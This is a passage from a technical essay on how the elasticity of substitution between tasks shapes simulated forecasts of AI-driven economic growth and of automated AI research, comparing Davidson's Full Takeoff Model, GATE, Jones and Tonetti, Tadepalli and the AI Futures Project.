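Averaging more studies reduces random error but not publication bias. If journals favour large effects, the average of many studies will be precise but biased. The bias raises estimates of σ in studies that estimate it directly and lowers them in studies that estimate 1/σ. A forecaster who builds a prior from uncorrected estimates of both types combines errors in opposite directions and has no reason to expect them to cancel.

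Averaging σ and averaging 1/σ can give different results even when the studies are unbiased. If two unbiased studies find σ values of 0.5 and 2, the average σ is 1.25, which implies that the inputs are substitutes. The average 1/σ is also 1.25, but this corresponds to σ = 0.8, which implies that the inputs are complements.

The correction is also uncertain. When one correction method puts σ above one and another puts it below, as happened for skilled and unskilled labour, treating each method as a competing model is more honest than centring a narrow prior on the latest estimate.

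### Checking the prior through its forecasts

Many people can judge whether an economy could have grown by 20% a year, but few can judge whether ρ = −0.2 is plausible. A prior predictive check therefore tests priors by the outcomes they imply. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) describes the procedure, in which the modeller draws values from the priors, runs the model without using the data, and checks whether the outcomes are plausible. A good prior allows every plausible outcome and gives almost no probability to impossible ones. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends choosing a few summary statistics and deciding which values would be extreme before comparing them with the simulations.

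For σ, the forecaster would plot the distribution of output that the priors on σ, α and X imply together. *PriorWeaver* (2025) presents software that does something similar for simpler models. Analysts draw the distribution they expect for the outcome, and the program plots it next to the one their priors produce. If the priors imply negative incomes, the analysts revise them.

Checks against the past are the most informative because the answers are known. Suppose a simulation uses the automation rate of 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti measured, and σ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.83. In about a fifth of draws, the output ceiling would have risen by more than 5% a year, faster than the American economy has grown over any long period.

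Davidson's simulations include a check of this kind. He redrew inputs whenever they implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median of one of his most important inputs from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. That input is the extra computing power needed to get from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He did not redraw the total computing power needed for full automation, because its distribution already took account of the limits of current AI and redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice. Similarly, once a forecaster has used past growth to shape the prior on σ, agreement with past growth is no longer independent support for the model.

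Checks against the future are weaker. In the earlier example, an even prior on σ between 0.5 and 2 gave a 50% chance of explosive growth before any data were used. A forecaster who finds that too high could revise the prior until the chance falls to 10%, but the simulation would then only return the forecaster's initial opinion. It is better to leave the prior unchanged and publish the implied chance next to it. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) also warns that a wrong model can pass predictive checks.

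Forecasters can also publish their draws so that readers can apply their own priors. A reader can convert an even prior on σ into an even prior on ρ by weighting each draw by 1/σ². In the first table, this lowers mean output from 218L to 96L without new runs. Reweighting works only within the range of the original draws, so a simulation that stopped at σ = 0.83 cannot be adjusted to include values above one. It is therefore safer to simulate a wide range and let readers narrow it.

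## Simulated forecasts for the whole economy

Economic growth increases investment in AI, and more AI speeds up growth, so a forecast for the whole economy has to simulate both together. Davidson did this in 2023 with the Full Takeoff Model, drawing its inputs at random thousands of times. *GATE* and the projection by Jones and Tonetti each use a single central value of σ instead.

Simulated forecasts differ widely. In Davidson's median simulation, world growth rises from 5% to 20% a year in 2.4 years. Jones and Tonetti's main projection puts American income per person in 2060 only 13% above its past trend. Some of this difference comes from σ, but most comes from how quickly AI takes over tasks.

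### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to adopt the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's documentation, sets out the three production functions at its core, which cover goods and services, research on computer hardware, and research on AI software. Each combines capital, human labour and AI work. The simulation moves forward in small steps, and the output of each step determines how much capital and computing power the next step starts with, and how many tasks AI can do.

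The automated share depends on the largest training run to date, measured in computing operations and adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations, and training one to perform 20% of them would take 10^32. Training runs cross this 10,000-fold gap as companies spend more and as chips and algorithms improve. Chips and algorithms improve faster once AI does part of the research, and AI's work in the rest of the economy raises output, which funds larger training runs.

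Davidson judged the size of the gap from scattered evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested only about 100-fold. He settled on 10,000-fold and considered anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold possible.

The best guess for the substitution parameter, ρ = −0.5, is based on evidence that Davidson called weakly relevant. Even after full automation, capital remains a bottleneck because machines and equipment do a fixed fraction of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work, with no additional capital, would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. Output can rise further only as the economy builds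 more capital. In software research, computing power for experiments plays the role of capital.

With best-guess inputs and no automation of research or production, rising investment alone would take about 12 years to cross the gap. If AI does part of that work, the time falls to about five years.

### Ten thousand simulations

Davidson then replaced each best guess with random draws from log-uniform distributions on either side of it. If ρ was drawn this way, no simulation treated tasks as substitutes, and explosive growth in the results would come from AI taking over the remaining tasks rather than from high values of σ.

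Davidson correlated some of the draws. He used a strong correlation between the growth of different kinds of AI investment, because he expected a world that spends heavily on chips to spend heavily on software research too. He used a medium correlation between the computing power needed for full automation and the size of the gap, since a very demanding final stage would leave more room for partial automation before it. He later thought he had made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results. He also redrew inputs that implied implausibly capable present-day AI, which narrowed the median gap to about 2,000-fold.

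The table gives the results in years. The simulated times cover only runs that reached full automation before 2100, which 89% of them did.

| Time in years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, AI research and development | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| From 5% to 20% annual world growth | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
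| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The mean time from 5% to 20% growth is 4.7 years, about twice the median, because some simulations take decades. The mean therefore makes the forecast look more gradual than the median does.

World output in the simulations accelerates well before AI can do everything. Its median doubling time is 21 years (growth of about 3% a year) ten years before full automation, 8.4 years (9%) five years before, and 2.4 years (33%) two years before. Growth passes the explosive threshold while people still do some of the work, even with ρ well below zero, because the share of tasks left to them is shrinking so fast. Davidson warned that these growth rates are probably too high, since the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

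The dates are now mainly of historical interest. In the median simulation, AI became able to automate all cognitive tasks in 2043. In the fastest 1%, this happened before the end of 2025, which did not occur in reality. The dates also depended heavily on Davidson's prior for the computing power needed for full automation, which he adapted from an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. When he lowered the prior's median from about 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median transition shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years. The documentation gives slightly different headline figures, 2045 and 3.6 years, presumably from another version of the inputs.

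### Which inputs mattered most

To rank the inputs, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. These had the largest effects on the speed of the transition, in order:

1. the computing power needed for full automation
2. the gap between 20% and full automation
3. how much research speeds up when research effort doubles
4. how much AI software improves for a given amount of research
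5. how much easier it is to automate AI research than other work
6. how strongly the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research
7. how far longer computation at the time of use can replace a larger training run

The sixth input is the equivalent of σ for research. The substitution parameter for goods and services is not on the list, because it affects the transition only through the money available for training. If world growth rose from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run would grow four percentage points faster. That is a small change compared with the roughly threefold annual growth in effective training compute that already comes from better chips, better algorithms and higher budgets.

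A ranking for output growth would probably put σ for goods and services much higher, because it determines how much output rises at a given automated share. Changing one input at a time also misses how inputs interact. For example, the research bottleneck has little time to take effect if the gap is narrow and AI passes through partial automation in a few months.

Davidson adjusted the simulated distribution to get his own forecast. He added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a transition lasting less than a year, mostly because AI progress might jump suddenly, which the model rules out. He also made transitions about 30% longer in general to allow for delays in deploying AI, moving workers and gathering data. The median barely changed, but the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th rose from 16 to 67. The thousands of simulations captured much less uncertainty than Davidson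 felt because they varied only the inputs of one model, and he also doubted the model itself.

### A newer simulation with random draws

Chen also simulates a whole economy with random draws, but studies demand rather than growth. The simulation varies all the parameters together across 2,000 draws. In the median draw, new kinds of work absorb the people AI displaces. In about 14% of draws, demand falls short by more than 30%, which Chen treats as a crisis.

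The depth of the crisis depends most on how fast AI improves and how fast new work for people appears. In Chen's main setting, σ = 1, output has no ceiling as AI input grows. Chen notes that the 14% share of draws is close to the chance of a major financial crisis in any given decade. This is weak support for the figure, because the share depends on the ranges Chen chose, while the frequency of financial crises comes from the historical record.

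### GATE

*GATE* has a default ρ of −0.65, based on a 2019 meta-analysis of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. That study put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI's researchers converted both ends into values of ρ and took the midpoint, −0.69, which they give as approximately −0.65. Taking the midpoint of the elasticities instead would have given 0.66, or ρ = −0.52. With half the tasks automated, this would raise the output ceiling from about 6 to about 8 times its starting level.

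Users can choose any ρ from −5 to −0.2, which corresponds to σ from 0.17 to 0.83. The upper limit is meant to keep tasks complements, so users of the public version cannot simulate an economy where tasks are substitutes.

The size of that range matters a lot. The table shows how much unlimited AI on the automated tasks would raise output before the economy had built any more capital. It applies the formulas from the first section to the default version, where displaced workers move freely to other tasks and labour has an exponent of 0.65.

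| ρ | σ | 30% of tasks automated | 90% of tasks automated | Average growth if 30% takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.3 times | 6 times | 10% a year |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 1.8 times | 45 times | 22% a year |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.0 times | 7,900 times | 59% a year |

Automating 30% of tasks within three years could therefore produce explosive growth at the top of the range. At the default, it could do so only if investment in new capital made up the difference. At the bottom of the range, growth would be no faster than China's in its best decades.

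In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson specified how fast spending on AI would grow. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner instead chooses each year how to divide output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research, to make people as well off as possible over the long run. By default the planner has perfect foresight, including about how many tasks each extra unit of computing power will automate. This probably makes early investment too high, since real investors would hesitate.

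An optional setting replaces the planner's perfect foresight with uncertain beliefs about how much computing power automation requires, which the planner revises as results come in. Epoch AI's researchers expect this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. Another option makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, as companies do when competitors benefit from their discoveries. Neither option treats σ as uncertain.

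Random draws of σ would also be awkward in *GATE*, which searches for the best plan over about 160 years at once. Each new value of σ requires a new search, which can fail to converge when inputs are extreme. The Full Takeoff Model needs no such search because it only runs forward from a starting point.

Other defaults also affect growth. Investing an amount equal to the whole capital stock in one year would waste about 70% of the money, which slows the build-up of capital. Caps on improvements in chips and algorithms limit AI input, because a dollar can eventually buy at most a billion times as much effective computing as at the start. The default gives no role to land or other resources that people cannot produce more of, which removes one limit on growth. If a user gives them a role, growth faces a bottleneck that remains even after AI performs every task.

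### Jones and Tonetti's projection

Jones and Tonetti set the inputs of their model to match American data since 1950 and then use it to simulate future growth. In the model, automation and research speed each other up, because better machines take over more tasks and the extra output pays for more research.

Jones and Tonetti have revised the projection several times. In the January 2026 version, with σ = 0.5, they projected that income per person would be 4% above its past trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. In the March version, with σ = 0.3, the gains are 3% and 13%. Jones's slides from May give 4% and 15%. Bayesian Investor's July blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts the elasticity in the model at 0.2.

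Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 barely changed the near-term figures, but it reversed the long-run result. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between growth and automation in one number, Φ. If Φ is above one, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite. If it is below one, growth settles at a steady rate, provided that the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Φ was 1.40 in the January version, which led to infinite income after roughly 178 years, and 0.95 in the March version, which leads to steady growth of 19% a year in the very distant future.

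They also give an approximation that shows where σ enters:

Φ ≈ (growth of people's own productivity + g/(1 − σ)) / (growth of total output)

Here g is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, and g/(1 − σ) is the growth rate of the output ceiling. Φ passes one at σ = 0.32 if people improve by 0.5% a year, g = 1.7%, and output grows by 3%. The capital–labour estimates run from 0.3 to 0.6, so the economy could fall on either side of this value.

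A rough formula in the March paper also gives the time until income becomes infinite. With growth starting at 2% a year, this time is about 170 years at σ = 0.5, 58 years at σ = 2/3 and 20 years at σ = 0.83. These times are probably too short, because in the one case Jones and Tonetti compare, the formula gives 23 years and the full simulation about 40.

The short times also conflict with past productivity growth, because they pair a high σ with the measured automation rate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, productivity has grown as if each worker had become about 2.4% more effective every year, and that automation at 1.7% a year accounts for all of that growth if σ is 0.3. Matching the same growth with a higher σ would require slower past automation.

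After that correction, σ has much less influence on a forecast that continues past trends. The ratio g/(1 − σ) drives future growth in the model, and history limits it to about 2.4% a year unless something else was getting worse. A high σ with slow automation and a low σ with faster automation therefore give nearly the same forecast. The value of σ becomes important when AI speeds up automation, because each extra percentage point of g adds 1/(1 − σ) points to the growth rate of the ceiling, or 1.4 points at σ = 0.3 and 3 points at σ = 2/3.

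Jones and Tonetti also vary σ in a simpler calculation. Suppose that AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that now account for a third of GDP, while everything else stayed the same. Output would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3, by 50% at σ = 0.5 and to 3.4 times its current level at σ = 0.75. The same formula gives 38 times at σ = 0.9. This is a one-time gain, so the growth rate depends on how many years the gain takes.

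### How much of the gap comes from σ

Jones and Tonetti test the other assumptions most cleanly by also running the March model with σ still at 0.3 but with machines improving as fast across the whole economy as they have in the computer industry. The human share then initially shrinks by about 4% a year instead of 1.7%. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's May slides, growth in this case reaches 13% by 2040. Changing the pace of automation therefore changed the forecast for 2060 far more than lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 did.

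In the January version, a one-time 25% increase in research productivity raised the gain in income by 2040 from 4% to 22%. Jones and Tonetti called the 25% figure somewhat arbitrary.

The growth of the output ceiling can serve as a common measure for comparing them with Davidson. In Davidson's median simulation, the human share of cognitive tasks falls from 80% to zero in 2.9 years. Even if it fell only to 20% in that time, it would be shrinking by 48% a year. The table combines each pace of automation with each value of σ, and adds a pace ten times slower than Davidson's. All rates are logarithmic, so the threshold for explosive growth is 26.2%.

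| Pace at which the human share shrinks | Ceiling growth at σ = 0.3 | Ceiling growth at σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (American private business since 1950) | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| 4.8% a year (a tenth of Davidson's pace) | 7% | 14% |
| 48% a year (Davidson's median simulation) | 68% | 143% |

Replacing σ = 0.3 with Davidson's 2/3 roughly doubles the growth of the ceiling. Using Davidson's pace of automation instead of the historical one multiplies that growth by 28, so on this measure nearly all of the gap comes from the pace of automation.

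The comparison makes Davidson's pace look somewhat too fast. His pace covers only cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, while the historical rate covers tasks that machines actually did. Output can also lag behind its ceiling while the economy builds the necessary capital. But these effects would have to slow the process by a large factor before σ became the main source of disagreement.

σ determines whether growth is explosive only when the human share shrinks at an intermediate rate. If the share shrinks by 1.7% a year, the ceiling grows explosively only if σ is at least 0.94. If the share shrinks by more than 26% a year, the ceiling grows explosively at any σ. If the share shrinks by 10% a year, halving every seven years, the threshold is σ = 0.62, which is in the middle of the values that forecasters use.

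### Objections to the slower forecast

Economists and AI researchers often disagree about the pace of AI-driven growth because they have different ideas of what AI is. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. According to the paper, the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks, whereas in practice companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is limiting output. The model cannot represent AI that improves itself, because it does not separate AI research from other research. Its inputs come from several decades of data, which give little weight to the past few years of AI progress.

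These points all concern how fast the human share shrinks or ideas accumulate, and would matter at any σ. Coey's suggestion of adding "digital workers" is similar. Machines in the model already replace people perfectly on the tasks they take over, so digital workers would change the forecast mainly by taking over more tasks sooner.

Coey's last point concerns the tasks that people keep. In the model, either machines or people do each task, and people improve at theirs by only 0.5% a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. If AI helped people do their remaining tasks better, the ceiling would rise without any further automation. If people improved by 2% a year, for example, the approximation above would give Φ = 1.48 instead of 0.98, the same change as raising σ from 0.3 to 0.57. An input that nobody has measured directly can therefore matter as much as the whole disagreement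 over the capital–labour elasticity. Coey has not built a model with these features.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes almost all of its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti's slower projection to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. The post predicts this will happen around the end of the decade and infers that Jones and Tonetti's projection puts it in the 2040s or later. The post argues that σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering after that point, because the remaining bottlenecks are things like energy instead of human labour.

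The logic is sound if robots can do all the work the economy needs, since full automation removes the ceiling at any σ. The evidence for the date is weaker. The post relies mainly on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, and offers little argument for extending the trend from cognitive to physical work. It also cites research on robot dexterity, which shows that better software can make up for some hardware limits but gives little indication of how fast factories could build the required number of robots.

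σ matters most if robots lag behind. Matthew Barnett estimated that people can do 34% of tasks remotely. If AI took over all of those tasks and no others, unlimited AI would raise output to at most 1.8 times its starting level at σ = 0.3, 3.5 times at σ = 2/3 and 64 times at σ = 0.9.

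## Simulated forecasts of automated AI research

AI could take over much of AI research well before it takes over most physical work, because researchers mostly write code, run experiments on computers and interpret the results. The calculation has the same form as for economic growth, but it projects growth in AI capability instead of growth in goods and services, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

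Forecasters mainly want to know whether automated AI research could produce a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing hardware and human researchers held fixed. Better AI would do more research and so produce better AI, but ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli gives AI technology a level A and writes its growth rate as

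g = δ R^λ / A^β

where δ is a constant and R is research output. R comes from the same production formula as before, with the number of human researchers L and the stock of chips behind X held fixed. The exponent λ is at most one, because people and AI systems working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When A rises by 1%, research output has to rise by β/λ per cent just to keep growth steady, and an explosion requires it to keep rising by more than that.

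Better technology raises research output in two ways. It makes AI more efficient, so the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already perform, and it makes AI more capable, so AI can perform more of the tasks. In the model, a 1% rise in A raises X by η per cent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ per cent. The smaller share raises the output ceiling by μ/(1 − σ) per cent. In the long run, research output grows at the slower of these two rates, η and μ/(1 − σ). Dividing each by β/λ gives

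efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

and an explosion occurs only if both are above one.

If only the capability returns fall short, AI supplies a huge amount of work, but research is held up by the tasks people still have to finish. If only the efficiency returns fall short, a nearly fixed amount of AI work is spread over more and more tasks. Even full automation would not help then, because research output would still be L + X and X would grow too slowly.

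σ enters only the capability returns. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 doubles them, and raising it to 0.83 multiplies them by almost six.

Nobody can measure η, μ or β separately, because A has no natural units. But both returns can be calculated from growth rates if research input and technology grew at steady rates over some past period. The efficiency returns equal the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. The capability returns equal the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research input.

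### From task length to the automated share

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli assumes that AI can perform every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, so the automated share is the fraction of all research hours spent on the shorter tasks.

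The calculation also depends on how research hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli assumes that, above some length, the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), a Pareto distribution with tail index k. With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do, however long the horizon already is.

Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days. At that rate the human-only share would shrink by about 92% a year. But some of this growth comes from larger training runs, which would not be possible in an explosion with fixed hardware. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth to better software. Counting only that portion, the human-only share would still shrink by about 69% a year, compared with a historical 1.7% a year for machines of all kinds.

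The evidence for the value of k is weak. It comes from METR's timings of skilled people on 96 software and research tasks, and only 15 of the tasks took longer than four hours, the threshold Tadepalli uses for the tail. The longest took 18.5 hours, so using k for projects lasting weeks or months means assuming that the pattern continues. Lowering the threshold to two hours gives k = 0.73, and lowering it to one hour gives 0.52. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear instructions, which real research often lacks.

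### Inputs and results

The simulation has six inputs. Growth rates in the table are logarithmic, so 0.92 means that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal |
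| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform |
| Tail index k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform |
| σ between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform |

At the baseline values, the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely enough for an explosion. The capability returns are 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling on research output about 11-fold.

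Tadepalli then drew all six inputs 200,000 times. Efficiency returns exceed one in 56% of draws, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. In 37% of draws only capability returns exceed one, in 7% only efficiency returns do, and in another 7% neither does. Tadepalli cautions against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence.

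The median capability return across the draws is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, mostly because the baseline values of k and σ are towards the top of their ranges. For example, 73% of draws from the prior for σ are below 0.61.

### How much depends on σ

To rank the inputs, Tadepalli uses the first-order Sobol index, which is the share of the variance in an outcome that learning one input exactly would remove on average. Let Y be 1 if a draw produces an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. The index for an input x is

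S = 1 − E[Var(Y | x)] / Var(Y)

To calculate it, one fixes x, lets the other inputs vary, and finds the remaining variance. One then averages this variance over all values of x and compares the average with the original variance, which here is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25.

Efficiency progress has an index of 0.45. The share of draws with an explosion rises from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Growth of research staff has an index of 0.11. σ and k each have an index of only 0.02, and the remaining two inputs have indices of 0.01 or less.

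The index is small because the capability returns usually exceed one whatever σ is. With the other inputs at their baselines, they are about 1.35 even at σ = 0. They grow without limit as σ approaches one, but an explosion also requires efficiency returns above one, which occur in only 56% of draws. Fixing σ and redrawing the other inputs from Tadepalli's distributions gives an explosion in about 34% of draws at σ = 0, 54% at σ = 0.5 and 56% at σ = 0.61.

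For the same reason, the cap on the prior hardly matters here, although it had a large effect on the mean output ceiling. The model excludes σ of one or more, where the capability condition would hold automatically. Giving those values a 10% probability would raise the share of draws with an explosion from 49% to just under 50%.

A first-order index also misses interactions between inputs. The six indices sum to about 0.61, so interactions account for roughly 39% of the variance. σ matters only when efficiency returns are above one and the human-only share shrinks fairly slowly. If a forecaster knew the other five inputs exactly, uncertainty about σ would account for about 15% of the original variance. The corresponding figure for efficiency progress is 76%.

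The low ranking of σ also depends on the speed of automation. If k were 0.73, the baseline capability returns would exceed one only for σ above 0.25, and if k were 0.52, only for σ above 0.47. Slower automation looks plausible under a second model, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. The model assumes that AI software becomes five times more efficient each year and specifies how much automation each gain produces. Under those assumptions, once AI does most of the research, software gains alone shrink the human-only share by 0.38 to 1.07 a year in log terms, compared with 1.16 at Tadepalli's baseline. At 0.38 a year, with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the capability condition holds only if σ is above 0.55, and two thirds of Tadepalli's prior lies below that.

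### The size of an acceleration

Tadepalli defines an explosion by what happens in the very long run, as A grows without limit. The definition doesn't describe how fast research goes in the meantime, which depends much more on σ. The table applies the production formula to research, assuming that AI performs 90% of the tasks.

| σ | Research output when X = 100L (× L) | Research output when X = 1,000L (× L) |
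|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.61 | 68 | 207 |
| 0.83 | 82 | 533 |

With AI input at 1,000 times the human research workforce, moving σ from 0.3 to 0.83 raises research output 20-fold. All four rows could come from draws that count equally as explosions. For a forecaster who wants to know whether ten years of progress might happen in one year, σ therefore matters much more than the index of 0.02 suggests.

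### Computing power for experiments

In Tadepalli's model, chips only run AI researchers. Real AI research also needs chips to train and test experimental models, and Tadepalli names this omitted need as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Including it would add another elasticity, between computing power for experiments and research labour, for which Whitfill and Wu obtained two conflicting estimates.

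The top of Tadepalli's range for research input growth, 1.15, partly accounts for this bottleneck. It comes from counting experimental computing as a research input with two thirds of the weight, and it would lower the baseline efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. The full effect would be larger, because experimental computing could not grow during an explosion with fixed hardware, and only the third of research input that comes from labour would increase. If the elasticity between computing and labour is one, the returns fall to about 0.33 × 0.92/1.15, or 0.26. If it is below one, fixed computing caps research output and no explosion can last. If it is above one, labour becomes the dominant input and the returns rise towards 0.80. This rough calculation puts the baseline below the threshold in every case, so an elasticity that the model leaves out could matter far more than the one it samples.

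A temporary acceleration could still be large. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4. At that value, AI software progress could speed up at most about sixfold. The table shows how much research output would rise if research labour grew while experimental computing stayed fixed, assuming the two start with equal weight.

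| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 46 | 102 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

The three rows are close together for a tenfold increase in labour but differ enormously for a millionfold increase, the scale that forecasts of an explosion involve.

### Davidson and Houlden

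In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, and Houlden instead assume that AI has already fully automated AI research, and they model what happens next. No human tasks remain, so their model doesn't need an elasticity between tasks.

Their model also measures research as a single quantity, in units equivalent to adding researchers who work in parallel, so it has no separate elasticity between computing and research labour to draw at random. Any slowdown from limited experiments would have to be included through the other inputs.

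The main uncertainty is the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The central estimate, based on progress in computer vision, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. A log-uniform distribution over that range would put the returns above one in 58% of draws, close to the 56% for Tadepalli's efficiency returns, which are the same idea. The two papers use different data, but both rely mainly on how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Neither measures how research would progress with a fixed supply of experiments.

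### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models substitution in more detail. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes the model, which divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it automates the remaining skills of AI researchers, and in the third, it improves itself without human help. The simulation draws its parameters at random and allows computing power to keep growing.

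The model has two elasticities of substitution. The first is between coding tasks, which are strong complements, with a median ρ of about −2 (σ of one third). The second is between coding labour and computing power, which combine to produce experiments. Its median ρ is −0.15, a little below the Cobb-Douglas value of zero, and its range includes zero. The forecasters' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

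This uncertainty has little effect on whether the model produces an explosion, because the model has a third factor, research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so it raises research output even when the number of experiments is fixed. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, the model produces what the project calls a "taste-only singularity". Neither elasticity is part of this condition, but both affect how soon AI reaches full automation and how much coding adds to the acceleration.

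In December 2025, 38% of simulations had a taste-only singularity. In the median simulation, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving. Growth in computing power can still lead to superintelligence without a taste-only singularity. With one forecaster's parameters, AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. The forecaster's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

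Unlike Tadepalli, the project correlates some of its draws, so AI's taste tends to improve quickly in simulations where its coding does. Tadepalli's model counts taste beyond that of the best human researchers only as an efficiency gain, so it leaves out this kind of explosion.

Kwa's note for METR started as a simplification of this model, cutting its 33 parameters to eight. It fixes both elasticities instead of sampling them. Tasks cannot substitute for each other (σ = 0), while labour and computing combine with an elasticity of one. The AI Futures Project had avoided a value of exactly one because unlimited computing would then produce unlimited progress even with a fixed workforce. Kwa finds that less implausible than they do, and adds that the ratio of labour to computing changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period of interest. The last table supports this argument for the slower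 scenarios, since 100 times the labour raises output 6.8-fold at ρ = −0.15 and 10-fold at ρ = 0.

Even with σ = 0, AI automates 99% of AI research by mid-2032 in Kwa's median simulation, and research output typically rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The results depend most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much automation each gain in AI capability produces. Labour's share of research input, which Kwa does draw at random, has only a modest effect.

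| Model | Substitution between research tasks | Substitution between computing and research labour |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | drawn, σ from 0 to 0.83 | left out |
| Davidson and Houlden | not needed, since AI does every task | no separate elasticity |
| AI Futures Project | drawn, median σ about 0.33 | drawn, median elasticity about 0.87 |
| METR | fixed at σ = 0 | fixed at an elasticity of 1 |

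New evidence on research taste has since changed the AI Futures Project's forecast much more than any plausible change in σ changes Tadepalli's. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The AI being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. The best model matched the top human score using 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37).

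This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into a more recent version of the AI Futures Project's model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this change naive, and it assumes that the trend will continue and that their tasks resemble research at leading AI companies. The tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, which probably favored AI. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, kept doubling about every 15 months.

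## Whether the forecasts reflect evidence or the prior

A simulation with 200,000 draws contains no more information about σ than the distribution it draws from. Critics can therefore argue that these forecasts mostly reflect the forecaster's assumptions. If so, a forecast should change a lot under a different prior but barely change with new data.

### What present data can show

Suppose AI receives 2% of total spending, about the same as software's share of American GDP. If AI input grows by a factor m while human work and the automated share stay the same, output grows by a factor of

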